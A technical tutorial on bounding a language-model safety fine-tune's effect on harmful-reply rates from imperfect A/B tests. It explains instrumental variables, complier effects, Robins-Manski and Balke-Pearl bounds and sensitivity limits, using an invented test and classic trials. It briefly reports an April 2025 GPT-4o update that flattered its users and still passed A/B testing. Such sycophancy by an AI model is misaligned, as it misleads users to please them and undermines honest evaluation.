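# Bounding the effect of a safety fine-tune from A/B tests when users are not assigned fully at random

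## What the test compares, and the three ways it can mislead

A safety fine-tune is a further round of training that a developer gives a working language model to make harmful replies rarer. In an A/B test, the developer splits the users of a live product at random between two versions and compares the outcomes. To find out whether the fine-tune worked, the developer can give some users the newly trained model (the tuned model), keep the others on the one it would replace (the old model), and count the harmful replies in each group.

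OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this kind of training for ChatGPT. The company starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal replies. It then has the model answer prompts, scores the answers with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. These signals can reward safety, among other things. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company made an update of this kind to ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, to improve its replies to people in distress.

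Google, Microsoft, Netflix and other large internet companies run thousands to tens of thousands of A/B tests every year, according to the textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation*. OpenAI runs a small one before it launches a model, and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. An A/B test measures effects only on the outcomes it records, so a developer who wants to know about harm has to measure it. In April 2025, an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users did well in the A/B test, and OpenAI later concluded that the test had lacked the right signals.

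The developer has to decide whether to give everyone the tuned model, so it needs to know how much harm would change if the same people asked the same things and only the model changed. The two groups' harm rates alone don't show this, because a lower rate in one group can have other causes. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports an estimated 65% fall in undesired replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm, over a period in which the company rolled out the improved model and additional safeguards together. That figure may accurately describe what users experienced, but it doesn't show how much of the fall came from the model. OpenAI also estimates that about 50 in every 100,000 messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, and only some of the replies to those go wrong. When harm is this rare, a small difference in who ends up in each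 group can affect the harm rates as much as the model does.

### Notation

Take one turn from each user in the test, a turn being one message and the reply to it. Three yes-or-no variables describe it.

- Z is the assigned variant, the model that the user's test group is meant to receive. Z = 1 means the tuned model and Z = 0 the old one.
- D is the served model, the one that in fact wrote the reply, with D = 1 for the tuned model.
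- Y is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. A grader, an automated classifier that is usually itself a language model, decides which.

We define the tuned model's causal effect using potential outcomes. Y(1) is the grade the turn would get if the tuned model answered it, and Y(0) is the grade it would get if the old model did. The effect on that turn is Y(1) − Y(0), which is −1 if the tuned model averts a harmful reply, +1 if it produces one that the old model would not have produced, and 0 otherwise. We can't observe both grades, because only one model's reply reaches the user. Similarly, D(1) and D(0) stand for the model that would serve the turn under each assignment, and the log records only one of them.

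The notation assumes that one user's assignment does not affect other users' replies. *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables* (Levis, Bonvini and colleagues, 2023) lists this among its basic assumptions. It may not hold in a chat product, because if a prompt that defeats the old model circulates on a forum, users with the tuned model will paste it in too.

### Four groups of turns

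In a real product, some replies come from a model other than the assigned variant because of how the product routes its traffic, so D does not always equal Z as it would in an ideal experiment. Statisticians call this noncompliance, a term from trials in which patients did not take their pills. *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1993) gives the standard treatment, which sorts the units of an experiment by the pair D(0), D(1).

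| Group | Served model if assigned old | Served model if assigned tuned | Example in a chat product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliers | Old | Tuned | A question about a recipe, which the assigned model simply answers |
| Always-takers | Tuned | Tuned | A message about self-harm, which a safety rule sends to the tuned model whatever the assignment |
| Never-takers | Old | Old | A message from a business customer whose contract fixes the old version |
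| Defiers | Tuned | Old | A message from a user who dislikes whichever model she gets and switches to the other in a menu |

The always-taker row is realistic, since OpenAI already reroutes sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Which group a message falls into depends on the routing rules as much as on the user. If the developer drops the safety rule, the message about self-harm becomes a complier. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments, likewise explains that in experiments generally, a different way of encouraging people to take a treatment produces a different set of compliers.

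We can't tell from the log which group a turn belongs to. If a turn was assigned to the tuned model and the tuned model answered it, the turn may be a complier or an always-taker. Imbens (2014) observes in *Instrumental Variables* that every observed pair of assignment and treatment fits two of the four groups.

The groups matter because they tend to differ in risk. Levis and colleagues construct a hypothetical trial in which the people at highest underlying risk take the treatment regardless of assignment and those at lowest risk never take it. A safety router is designed to sort turns in much the same way.

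### Three effects

"The effect of the fine-tune" can mean three quantities, and they need not agree.

The **effect of assignment**, also called the intention-to-treat effect (ITT), is the change in harm from being assigned to the tuned model's test group, regardless of which model then answers. A developer who plans to launch with the same routing rules and fallbacks as in the test may need to know little else.

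The **complier effect** is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over compliers only, meaning turns with D(0) = 0 and D(1) = 1. Economists call it the local average treatment effect, or LATE. It is an odd quantity to want, but its attraction is that we can estimate it from the data. Imbens, who helped invent it, concedes that nobody can list the compliers, and reports that the economist Angus Deaton finds the effect hard to make sense of.

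The **population effect**, usually called the average treatment effect (ATE), is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over all turns. It is the change in harm if the tuned model answered every turn instead of the old one. A developer who plans to retire the old model entirely wants to know this effect.

### An invented test

The data in the following table are invented. The developer planned a 50/50 split and sampled one turn per user, with 100,000 users in each arm. An arm is all the users who share an assignment.

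| Assigned variant (Z) | Served model (D) | Turns | Harmful turns | Harmful per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Tuned | 95,000 | 38 | 40 |
| Tuned | Old | 5,000 | 12 | 240 |
| Old | Tuned | 2,000 | 10 | 500 |
| Old | Old | 98,000 | 110 | 112 |

The tuned arm has 38 + 12 = 50 harmful turns per 100,000 and the old arm has 10 + 110 = 120, so the raw difference is −70 per 100,000. As a description of these users, this figure needs no assumption. To read it as the effect of assignment, the developer needs *independence*, which means that assignment is unrelated to how users would fare, or which model would serve them, under either assignment. Random assignment ensures this by design. *Assumptions and Bounds in the Instrumental Variable Model* (Richardson and Robins, 2024) distinguishes several versions of the condition. The strongest, in which assignment (Z) is independent of all the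 potential outcomes jointly, arises most naturally when someone intervenes from outside to randomize. When assignment is not fully random, a developer can make the weaker assumption that independence holds among users who share the same recorded traits, such as country and subscription plan.

Chance also affects the result. With only 50 and 120 events, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about ±26 per 100,000, so the invented test is compatible with a difference anywhere from about −96 to −44 per 100,000, counting only sampling error.

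**The complier share.** The tuned model served 95% of turns in its own arm and 2% in the other. The difference, 0.93, is the effect of assignment on which model serves a turn. The *relevance* assumption requires this effect to be nonzero, and it is the only condition that anyone can check directly from the data.

Interpreting 0.93 as the share of compliers requires both independence and *monotonicity*, which means that no turn is a defier, or D(1) ≥ D(0) for every turn. Under monotonicity, the 2% of turns in the old arm that the tuned model answered must be always-takers, and the 5% of turns in the tuned arm that the old model answered must be never-takers. Independence implies that both arms contain the same mixture of types, up to chance, so the remaining 93% are compliers.

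We can't confirm from logs that there are no defiers, because we would have to see the same turn under both assignments. The case has to rest on how the product works. Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, give an example in which monotonicity, the assumption that there are no defiers, is unlikely to hold. Two officials screen applicants for a social programme, and one admits more people than the other. Monotonicity would require the lenient official to admit everyone the strict one would admit, but this is unlikely if each weighs several criteria in their own way. The same problem can arise in an A/B test if each arm has its own version of the router. A simple safeguard is to make the treatment unavailable in the control arm. Locher, Richardson and Stensrud (2026), in *Informative inference on the average treatment effect with instrumental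 variables*, point out that in medical trials this rules out both always-takers and defiers. For a chat product, it would mean that the tuned model never answers a turn in the old arm.

The ratio estimate, the usual estimate of the complier effect, is the raw difference divided by the complier share: −70 / 0.93, or about −75 per 100,000. Statisticians call Z, used in this way, an instrumental variable or instrument. Never-takers get the old model in both arms and always-takers get the tuned one in both arms, so assignment should make no difference to harm among them. There are also no defiers, so the whole difference of 70 harmful turns must have arisen among the 93,000 compliers.

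We can check the argument by separating the groups in each cell. The 95,000 turns that the tuned model answered in its own arm consist of 93,000 from compliers and 2,000 from always-takers. In the old arm, always-takers had 10 harmful turns. Subtracting these leaves 28 harmful turns among compliers, or 30 per 100,000. The same subtraction for the old model gives 110 − 12 = 98 harmful turns, or 105 per 100,000, so the difference is again −75 per 100,000.

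The step about never-takers and always-takers needs the *exclusion restriction*, which says that assignment affects harm only through the served model. If Y(z, d) is the grade when the assignment is z and the served model is d, then Y(0, d) = Y(1, d). Imbens describes this as typically the most controversial of the assumptions, and randomization does not guarantee it. In his example, researchers sent doctors a letter urging them to give flu vaccinations. A doctor who gets the letter may also take other precautions, in which case the letter protects patients who never had the injection. In a chat product, the restriction fails if the tuned arm also gets a new output filter or warning banner. It can also fail less visibly, through earlier replies in the same conversation. Suppose the tuned model wrote the first five replies and the old model, as a fallback, wrote the sixth. If the sampled turn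 is the sixth, D is 0, but the earlier replies have already shaped the user's question and the old model's input.

The −75 figure depends on all four assumptions, while the −70 depends only on independence. Small violations of monotonicity cause limited error in the −75. Imbens shows that when there are defiers, the ratio is a weighted combination of the effects on compliers and defiers, with a negative weight on the defiers' effect. If 1% of turns in the invented test were defiers, and the tuned model lowered harm among them by 500 per 100,000, the true complier effect would be about −80 instead of −75.

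### Three faults that are easy to confuse

**Assignment may depend on who the users are.** This violates independence and biases even the raw difference between the arms. Suppose the two models were equally safe, but a minority of users who ask risky questions received harmful replies at a rate of 1,020 per 100,000, and everyone else at a rate of 20. If the risky users made up 3% of the tuned arm and 10% of the old arm, the arms' rates would be 50 and 120 per 100,000, as in the invented table, even though the fine-tune had no effect. Recruiting more users would reduce the random error in the estimate but not the bias.

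**The served model may differ from the assigned one.** With such noncompliance, the raw difference still measures the effect of assignment, but ignoring assignment and comparing turns by the model that wrote them can mislead. In the invented table, the tuned model produced 48 harmful replies in 97,000 turns, about 49 per 100,000, and the old model produced 122 in 103,000, about 118. The difference, −69, is close to the others only by luck. The tuned model has a rate of 40 in its own arm and 500 in the old arm, because the router sent it different turns. In the simulated data that EGAP supplies with its guide, the treatment raises the outcome of compliers by 50, but a comparison of treated with untreated people gives only 20.

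**Users may be missing from the data.** In this case, assignment was random, but the log omits some of the assigned users. The warning sign is a sample ratio mismatch, which means that the observed split between variants differs from the planned one. *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* (2019) ranks it among the most useful indicators of bad data. lukasvermeer.nl's *Taxonomy Of Causes* gives the example of a variant that starts later than the other and so misses everyone who visited only between the two start times. Such losses bias the result because they are selective. A chat product could lose users selectively if, for instance, people whom the tuned model refuses close the app before it sends its records.

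Equal arm sizes are weaker evidence of a fair comparison than they seem. They don't rule out assignment by traits, since a developer can put all its business customers in one arm and still have 100,000 users in each. When harm is rare, they may not rule out selective loss of users either. With 200,000 users and a fair split, the size of an arm differs from its expected value by more than 438 about one time in twenty. In the invented test, losing just 70 users from the tuned arm would account for the entire difference if each of their sampled turns had been harmful, and a check on the ratio of arm sizes would not detect a loss that small.

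### What bounds are

Data that can't determine an effect exactly may still limit it to a range. Suppose a grader labels 90 of 100 replies and finds 3 harmful. The other 10 could all be harmless or all be harmful, so the total number of harmful replies is between 3 and 13.

The bounds 3 and 13 are sure to contain the truth between them if the stated assumptions hold. They are also sharp, meaning that no narrower interval is sure to contain it. Bounds on a causal effect come from the same reasoning, but the missing value is the grade of the reply the other model would have written, rather than a label. Even if all four assumptions hold, the invented test lacks two of the values needed to calculate the population effect: the harm the old model would have done on always-taker turns, and the harm the tuned model would have done on never-taker turns. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*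 (2016) concludes that, in general, nobody can estimate the average effect for either group without additional assumptions.

Researchers seldom report such intervals. Locher and colleagues cite a survey of more than 300 instrumental-variable studies in leading journals of medicine, epidemiology, economics and political science, none of which used them. One reason may be that the bounds are often wide and a larger experiment does little to narrow them. A hundred times as many users would cut the margin of error on the raw difference from 26 per 100,000 to less than 3, but the gap between the bounds would barely change.

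## Theory: bounds when assignment is random but some users get the other model

Suppose the developer in the invented test assigned users at random, and assignment affects harm only through the served model. The raw difference of −70 per 100,000 is then a fair estimate of the effect of assignment, but the developer still can't know the population effect because of noncompliance. The old model answered 5,000 of the 100,000 turns in the tuned arm, and the tuned model answered 2,000 of the 100,000 in the old arm. We ignore sampling error here.

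### Filling in the unseen grades

We have no grade for the reply the other model would have written on each turn. The simplest way to bound the population effect is to set all the missing grades to the values most favourable to the tuned model, then to the least favourable. Without using assignment, the effect over the 200,000 invented turns could be anything from −48,537 to +51,463 per 100,000. *Partial Identification of the Average Treatment Effect Using Instrumental Variables* (Swanson, Hernán and colleagues, 2018) explains that such an interval is always exactly 100 percentage points wide for a yes-or-no outcome, so it always includes zero.

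Random assignment makes the two arms alike, so the tuned model would harm the same share of turns in each arm as it would overall. Each arm therefore gives its own interval for that share, and the true share must lie in both.

Take the tuned model's harm rate, P(Y(1) = 1). In the arm with assignment z, the turns that the tuned model answered have known grades. The rest have unknown ones, which could all be 0 or all be 1. Therefore

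P(Y = 1, D = 1 | Z = z) ≤ P(Y(1) = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1, D = 1 | Z = z) + P(D = 0 | Z = z).

In the tuned arm of this made-up example, the tuned model gave 38 harmful replies and the old model answered 5,000 turns, so the tuned model's harm rate is between 38 and 5,038 per 100,000 turns. In the old arm, the tuned model gave 10 harmful replies and the old model answered 98,000 turns, so the bounds are 10 and 98,010. The second row shows the old model's bounds, calculated the same way.

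| Harm rate if one model answered every turn (invented data, per 100,000) | From the tuned arm | From the old arm | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | 38 to 5,038 | 10 to 98,010 | 38 to 5,038 |
| Old model | 12 to 95,012 | 110 to 2,110 | 110 to 2,110 |

The population effect is the tuned model's rate minus the old model's. Its lower bound is the tuned model's minimum rate minus the old model's maximum, 38 − 2,110 = −2,072. Its upper bound is the tuned model's maximum rate minus the old model's minimum, 5,038 − 110 = +4,928. These are the Robins-Manski bounds, which James Robins derived in 1989 and Charles Manski in 1990. Many authors call them the natural bounds.

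The interval is 7,000 per 100,000 wide, a hundred times the observed difference of 70. Its width equals the total noncompliance of 7 percentage points, the sum of the 5,000 and the 2,000. Swanson and colleagues note that the width can never exceed total noncompliance, so better routing is the direct way to shrink it. To show that the fine-tune reduces harm, the developer needs an upper bound below zero. Per 100,000 turns, the upper bound is 38 plus the number of turns in the tuned arm that the old model answered, minus 110. With the harm counts unchanged, it is negative only if the old model answered fewer than 72 of every 100,000 turns in the tuned arm, so the tuned model would have to answer more than 99.9% of them.

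### When the bounds can be tighter

The derivation assumed only that assignment is independent of each potential grade separately. Randomization justifies the stronger assumption that assignment is independent of the pair (Y(0), Y(1)) jointly. Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl used linear programming to find the sharp bounds under this stronger assumption, and published them in 1997. Their lower bound is the largest of eight expressions and their upper bound is the smallest of eight others. In each set, four of the expressions are the Robins-Manski ones.

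An altered version of the invented table shows how the extra expressions can tighten a bound. Suppose the old model had given 200 harmful replies among its 5,000 turns in the tuned arm, instead of 12. Random assignment implies that the old arm also contains 200 turns per 100,000 that would get a harmful reply from the old model if assigned to the tuned arm. Only 120 turns in the old arm got a harmful reply, so at least 80 of the 200 must have gone to the tuned model there and received a harmless one. At least 80 of the 5,000 unseen grades in the tuned arm must therefore be harmless, which lowers the tuned model's maximum rate from 5,038 to 4,958 per 100,000.

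Swanson and colleagues list four inequalities and state that the Balke-Pearl bounds are narrower than the Robins-Manski bounds if and only if the data violate at least one of them. In the A/B test, the inequalities require the old model to have no more harmful turns, and no more harmless turns, in the tuned arm than in the old arm. The tuned model must likewise have no more of either in the old arm than in the tuned arm. The formulas support only half of the "if and only if" claim, because a violation is necessary for narrower bounds but a small one does not narrow them. For example, if the old model had 115 harmful turns in the tuned arm and 110 in the old arm, the data would violate the first inequality, but both methods would give the same bounds. In *Partial Identification under Imperfect Compliance via Cross-World Correlation Restriction*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that data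 from a trial of letters urging doctors to vaccinate against flu fail the four conditions, but the Balke-Pearl interval they computed is still 88 percentage points wide, the full amount of noncompliance.

The invented table satisfies all four inequalities, so both methods give −2,072 to +4,928.

These inequalities also determine whether the data are compatible with monotonicity. Ruling out defiers does not narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from the always-takers and never-takers, and monotonicity does not restrict what their outcomes would have been under the other model. Tian and colleagues show that assuming a minimum share of defiers can narrow it. If all 2,000 turns that the tuned model answered in the old arm were from defiers, there would be no always-takers, and the interval would shrink to −74 to +2,938. The upper end would still be far above zero, and the assumption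 is hard to believe because a safety rule sends certain messages to the tuned model in both arms.

Richardson and Robins prove that four versions of the independence assumption give the same sharp Balke-Pearl bounds. Only the strongest requires assignment to be independent of all the potential grades and potential served models together. Another requires assignment to be independent of a hidden trait that accounts for the link between the served model and harm. This version lets assignment and the served model share a cause, provided the cause is unrelated to the hidden trait. For example, a data centre might place more of its users in the tuned arm and also have more outages that send turns to the old model. The bounds still hold if its users are no riskier than others.

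They also prove that the data don't rule out any combination of harm rates from the two models' intervals. This is why we could bound each rate separately, subtract, and still get a sharp interval for the effect.

### What the data can refute

The two arms' intervals for the same harm rate must overlap. If they don't, independence or the exclusion restriction is false. For each model d and each pair of arms z and z′, overlap requires that

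P(Y = 1, D = d | Z = z) + P(Y = 0, D = d | Z = z′) ≤ 1.

This is the instrumental inequality. A developer can use it to reject the assumptions, but it has little power when harm is rare. In the invented test, the old arm limits the old model's harm rate to at most 2,110 per 100,000. The tuned arm would contradict this limit only if the old model gave more than 2,110 harmful replies in the 5,000 turns it answered there, a harm rate above 42%. The corresponding contradiction for the tuned model is impossible because it would require more than 5,038 harmful replies in the old arm, where the tuned model answered only 2,000 turns.

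A simulation in *bpbounds examples*, a tutorial for a software package that computes these bounds, shows the same weakness. It generates 10,000 units in which assignment directly changes the outcome, so the exclusion restriction is false. The data violate the inequality when the direct effect is 20 percentage points but satisfy it when the effect is 5 points. Five points is 5,000 per 100,000, about seventy times the whole difference between the arms in the invented test. The stricter check, which also assumes monotonicity, did fail at 5 points, but that failure could equally mean that defiers exist.

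Passing the inequality is therefore very weak evidence in a test like the invented one. A new output filter in the tuned arm could account for all 70 averted harmful turns, and the data would still satisfy the inequality by a wide margin.

### The vitamin A trial

Balke and Pearl illustrated their method with a trial of vitamin A supplements for children in 450 villages, 229 of which were assigned to the supplement. The trial resembles a safety test in that deaths were rare and noncompliance was common. *bpbounds examples* gives the following counts.

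| Assigned | Received | Children | Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A | Vitamin A | 9,675 | 12 | 124 |
| Vitamin A | Nothing | 2,419 | 34 | 1,406 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 11,588 | 74 | 639 |

Mortality was 380 per 100,000 in the villages assigned to vitamin A and 639 in the others, a difference of −258. Dividing by the 80% of children who took the supplement gives a complier effect of −323. The tutorial's bounds on the population effect, restated as deaths, run from −539 to +19,462 per 100,000.

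Nobody in the control villages received the supplement, so the death rate without it is known exactly. All the uncertainty comes from the 2,419 children who were assigned vitamin A and did not get it. The upper bound is reached if all of them would have died had they taken it. This is medically implausible, but random assignment and the exclusion restriction do not rule it out, so the interval under these two assumptions is about 77 times as wide as the observed difference.

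Ignoring these children would also be wrong, because they died at more than twice the rate of the control group and eleven times the rate of the children who took the supplement. The supplement therefore did not reach some of the children at greatest risk. Similarly, in the invented A/B test, the old model's harm rate was 240 per 100,000 on the turns it answered in the tuned arm, compared with 112 per 100,000 in its own arm.

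Rare outcomes cause the trouble only when noncompliance is this large. Tian and colleagues re-analyse a trial of pain relief in labour among women with severe preeclampsia, where total noncompliance was about 9 percentage points, slightly more than in the invented test. But 18% of the women assigned to an epidural had a caesarean, against 12% of the others. With an outcome that common, the lower bound on the population effect is +2.9 percentage points, so the effect is positive without further assumptions.

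### Bounding within recorded groups

Levis and colleagues show how to use recorded traits such as country and subscription plan. Compute the bounds separately within each group of users who share the same recorded traits, then average the lower bounds and the upper bounds, weighting each group by its share of all users:

Σ P(x) · lower(x) ≤ population effect ≤ Σ P(x) · upper(x).

This has two benefits. The first is that the bounds are valid even when assignment was random only within groups. In the earlier example of two equally safe models, risky users made up 3% of the tuned arm and 10% of the old arm, which produced a spurious difference of −70. Suppose those users were all on one subscription plan, the developer had randomized within each plan at different rates, and every turn went to its assigned model. Both arms would then have 1,020 harmful turns per 100,000 on that plan and 20 per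 100,000 on the others, so the bounds within each plan and their average would all be zero.

Each group needs users in both arms. If a developer puts every business customer in the old arm, the tuned arm has no business customers to compare them with. The recorded traits must also capture everything about users that influenced assignment. If enthusiasts on each plan opted into the tuned arm, averaging over plans does not remove the resulting bias.

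The second benefit is that the interval may shrink. Levis and colleagues prove that when assignment is independent of a recorded trait, and the assumptions hold both with and without it, the adjusted Balke-Pearl bounds are never wider than the unadjusted ones. In their hypothetical trial, two traits completely determine whether a person is a complier, defier, always-taker or never-taker. Their figures imply an unadjusted interval of about −7 to +24 percentage points, and the adjusted interval is about +8.4 to +9.4.

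The gain is that large because 15% of the people in the trial are defiers and the traits identify them. In a group made up entirely of defiers, everyone gets the model they were not assigned, so outcomes under both models are observed. Most A/B tests have no such group. If the tuned model answers more turns in its own arm within every plan, and the four inequalities hold there too, the width of each plan's interval equals that plan's noncompliance rate, and the average width is again 7,000 per 100,000. If the recorded traits identify the business customers whose contract fixes the old version, the developer knows exactly who the never-takers are but still has no replies from the tuned model to their messages.

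Very fine groups also cause a statistical problem. The lower bound in each group is the largest of several noisy estimates, so it tends to be too high. Levis and colleagues offer one estimator that relies on near-ties being rare, and another that replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation but gives somewhat wider bounds.

### Limiting how far routing may depend on hidden risk

The Robins-Manski bounds allow any relation between the served model and harm, including one in which the tuned model would harm every user who did not get it. *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) limits that relation and combines the limit with the assumptions about assignment. Its bounds require neither monotonicity nor a treatment effect that is the same for everyone.

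The limit is a number Λ (lambda), which is at least 1. Within each arm, compare the odds that the tuned model serves a turn with the odds after we learn how that turn would be graded under one of the models. Learning the grade may multiply the odds by at most Λ or divide them by at most Λ:

1/Λ ≤ odds(D = d | Y(d) = y, Z = z) / odds(D = d | Z = z) ≤ Λ.

With Λ = 1, routing within an arm is unrelated to hidden risk. In the tuned arm of the invented example, the odds of getting the tuned model are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. With Λ = 12, the odds for turns on which the tuned model would do harm could be between 1.6 to 1 and 228 to 1.

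By Bayes' rule, the same limit applies to the unseen grades. If a share a of a model's replies in an arm are harmful, the harm rate it would have had on that arm's other turns lies between a/Λ and a·Λ. The same rule applies to the share of harmless replies, but this tightens the bounds only when harm is common.

In the paper's example, which has common outcomes, half the participants in a hypothetical trial are assigned to a treatment; 70% of them take it, as do 30% of the other half. Among those who were assigned the treatment and took it, 60% have the outcome. With Λ = 1.6, the unseen rate under treatment among the remaining 30% of that arm is between 37.5% and 75%. The upper bound is 75% rather than 96% because the 40% without the outcome can't shrink by more than a factor of 1.6 either. Across the whole arm, the outcome rate under treatment is between 53.3% and 64.5%. For the other arm,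 it is between 33.2% and 59.4%. Random assignment requires the same rate under treatment in both arms, so that rate must be between 53.3% and 59.4%.

Repeating these steps for the untreated outcome bounds the population effect between +13.1 and +29.3 percentage points. The instrument alone gives −11.8 to +48.2, and the limit on hidden risk alone, with the arms averaged instead of intersected, gives −4.7 to +32.1. Even the overlap of these two intervals includes zero. Only the joint calculation shows that the effect is positive, and it does so up to Λ = 3.203. Λ must be at least 1.375, because below that the two arms' intervals no longer overlap.

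That minimum is much higher in the invented table, with one Λ for both arms. The tuned arm gives an upper bound of 38 + 2Λ per 100,000 on the tuned model's harm rate, since 5,000 unseen turns at 40 per 100,000 would produce 2 harmful replies. The old arm gives a lower bound of 10 + 490/Λ on the same rate. At Λ = 3, the upper bound is 44 and the lower bound is 173, which is a contradiction. The bounds meet at about Λ = 10.1, where both equal 58.

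The contradiction arises because the safety rule sent the tuned model risky turns in the old arm, raising its harm rate there to 500 per 100,000, compared with 40 in its own arm. Routing that depends so heavily on risk is inconsistent with a small Λ. But the data refute only the combination of a small Λ, independence and exclusion, so a developer who doubts the randomization could attribute the contradiction to failed randomization instead.

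| Λ (invented data, per 100,000) | Tuned model's harm rate | Old model's harm rate | Population effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 51 to 62 | 110 to 137 | −86 to −48 |
| 20 | 38 to 78 | 110 to 155 | −117 to −32 |
| 36 | 38 to 110 | 110 to 191 | −153 to about 0 |
| 100 | 38 to 238 | 110 to 334 | −296 to +128 |
| No limit | 38 to 5,038 | 110 to 2,110 | −2,072 to +4,928 |

The conclusion that the fine-tune reduces harm holds up to an odds ratio of about Λ = 36. Equivalently, the sign can change only if the tuned model would have given at least 72 harmful replies on the 5,000 turns that the old model answered in the tuned arm, compared with the old model's 12. It seems unlikely that a safety fine-tune would make the model six times as harmful on those turns, though it could happen if most of them were of a kind absent from the training data.

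The limit can also differ between arms. A safety rule creates strong selection in the old arm, but fallbacks in the tuned arm may come mainly from outages and contracts that have little to do with risk. Leaving the old arm unlimited and setting Λ = 3 in the tuned arm gives bounds of −657 to −66. The lower bound is looser, but the conclusion that the fine-tune helps no longer depends on an assumption about the safety rule.

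Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen stress that a value of Λ can be compatible with the data without being plausible. Λ has to be chosen from knowledge of the router. They also assume only the weaker form of independence, and show that the joint form can tighten the bounds when Λ is above 3. Every row of the table uses a Λ above 3, so its intervals are valid for a randomized test but may be wider than necessary. Using Λ still assumes that assignment is random. A separate limit, c-dependence, applies when assignment may depend on hidden traits.

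### Which effect should guide the decision

The complier effect in the hypothetical test is −75 per 100,000, but the interval for the population effect contains zero unless we assume a limit on the unobserved harm. People have long disagreed about whether a decision-maker may act on the complier effect.

In *Think Globally, Act Globally*, the epidemiologists Swanson and Hernán (2014) argue for the population effect. Some defenders of the complier effect say that compliers are the people whose treatment a policy can change. Swanson and Hernán answer that each instrument has its own compliers, so it is unclear why any one set should be of primary interest. Imbens had compared the complier effect to the result of a trial that enrolled only men. They reply that such a trial is useful either for treating men or for extrapolating to women. The complier effect cannot be used in the first way, because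 nobody can identify the compliers in order to treat them. Extrapolating from compliers to other people requires similar effects in both groups, and researchers often turn to the complier effect because they expect effects to differ. Swanson and Hernán add that the complier effect does not extend naturally to treatments that change over time. A chat in which different models write successive replies is one such treatment.

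They also doubt that monotonicity holds in many observational studies. Suppose one physician usually prescribes a drug, but not to patients with diabetes, and another usually withholds it, but prescribes it to patients who are physically active. An active patient with diabetes would get the drug only from the second physician, and is therefore a defier.

They propose keeping the population effect as the target and narrowing its bounds with subject knowledge. In the flu vaccine trial, the bounds on the change in hospitalization run from −24 to +64 percentage points. These bounds narrow to −7 to +2 if there are no defiers, at most 10% of never-takers would be hospitalized when vaccinated, and at most 10% of always-takers would be hospitalized when unvaccinated. Lowering the cap for never-takers to 5% gives −7 to −2, which establishes a benefit. If these caps are right, the complier estimate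 of −12 points overstates the benefit of vaccinating everyone.

Imbens (2014), in *Rejoinder of "Instrumental Variables"*, uses two examples with identical population bounds to defend reporting the complier effect. The treatment has a substantial negative effect on a subpopulation in one example and a substantial positive effect in the other, a difference that someone who saw only the bounds would miss. He also points out that the people in a study need not be a random sample of those the policy will reach, so even the study's average effect may not be the one a policymaker wants.

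Changing one number in the invented table reproduces his point. Suppose the old model gave 100 harmful replies in the tuned arm instead of 12. The tuned arm's total rises to 138, against 120 in the other arm, and the complier effect becomes +19 per 100,000, so the fine-tune now harms the users it reaches. The population bounds are still −2,072 to +4,928, because they depend only on the harmful replies each model gave in its own arm and on the amount of noncompliance.

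The objection about defiers also matters little when harm on the noncompliant turns is this rare. Tian and colleagues give bounds on the complier effect that allow defiers. For the original invented table, these bounds are −88 to −63 per 100,000. They are narrow because the noncompliant turns contain only 10 and 12 harmful replies, which leaves little to reassign. For the flu trial, the bounds are much wider and include zero (−41 to +5 percentage points). In a trial of two ways to repair a ruptured aneurysm, the bounds on the complier effect on survival exclude zero (+0.4 to +24.8 points), although the population bounds include it (−26.0 to +29.7).

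How much this matters also depends on the share of compliers. In the flu trial it was only 12%, so Swanson and Hernán have good reason to object that a complier effect there describes a minority that can't be identified. In the invented test it is 93%, but the remaining 7% includes the messages that a safety rule singles out, so a developer can't assume that the effect on those messages is similar.

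A launch decision depends on a third figure, the change in harm from the product as it now runs. Suppose the developer currently runs the product as in the old arm, including the safety rule, and is considering having the tuned model answer everything. Harm would go from 120 harmful replies per 100,000 turns to between 38 and 5,038, a change of between −82 and +4,918. This choice does not depend on what the old model would have done on the 2,000 turns that the safety rule already diverts. The launch reduces harm if the tuned model would give fewer than 82 harmful replies on the 5,000 turns it did not answer in its own arm. The developer could estimate that number by replaying those prompts through the tuned model.

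## Theory: bounds when assignment depends on user traits

The intervals so far relied on random assignment, at least within groups of users who share recorded traits. A developer who lets cautious users opt in to the tuned model, or who launches it country by country, can't rely on this. The raw difference of −70 harmful turns per 100,000 in the invented test may then come partly or wholly from differences between the users in the two arms. If assignment could depend on risk without limit, the developer could conclude almost nothing from the test. The developer can instead assume a limit on this dependence, calculate the resulting interval, and see how far the limit can be raised before the conclusion fails.

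### The limit c

*Identification of Treatment Effects under Conditional Partial Independence* (Masten and Poirier, 2017) proposes a limit of this kind, called c-dependence, on who takes a treatment in studies without an instrument. *Breakdown Analysis for Instrumental Variables with Binary Outcomes* (Picchetti, 2025) applies it to assignment in studies with noncompliance.

Write Y(D(z)) for the grade a turn would get under assignment z, whichever model then answered it. For both assignments (z = 0 or 1) and both grades (y = 0 or 1), c-dependence requires

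|P(Z = 1 | Y(D(z)) = y) − P(Z = 1)| ≤ c.

In the invented test, half the users are in the tuned arm. With c = 0.05, the turns that would go wrong under a given assignment had a 45% to 55% chance of being in the tuned arm. With c = 0, assignment is independent of harm. Once c reaches the share of the larger arm, the condition restricts nothing.

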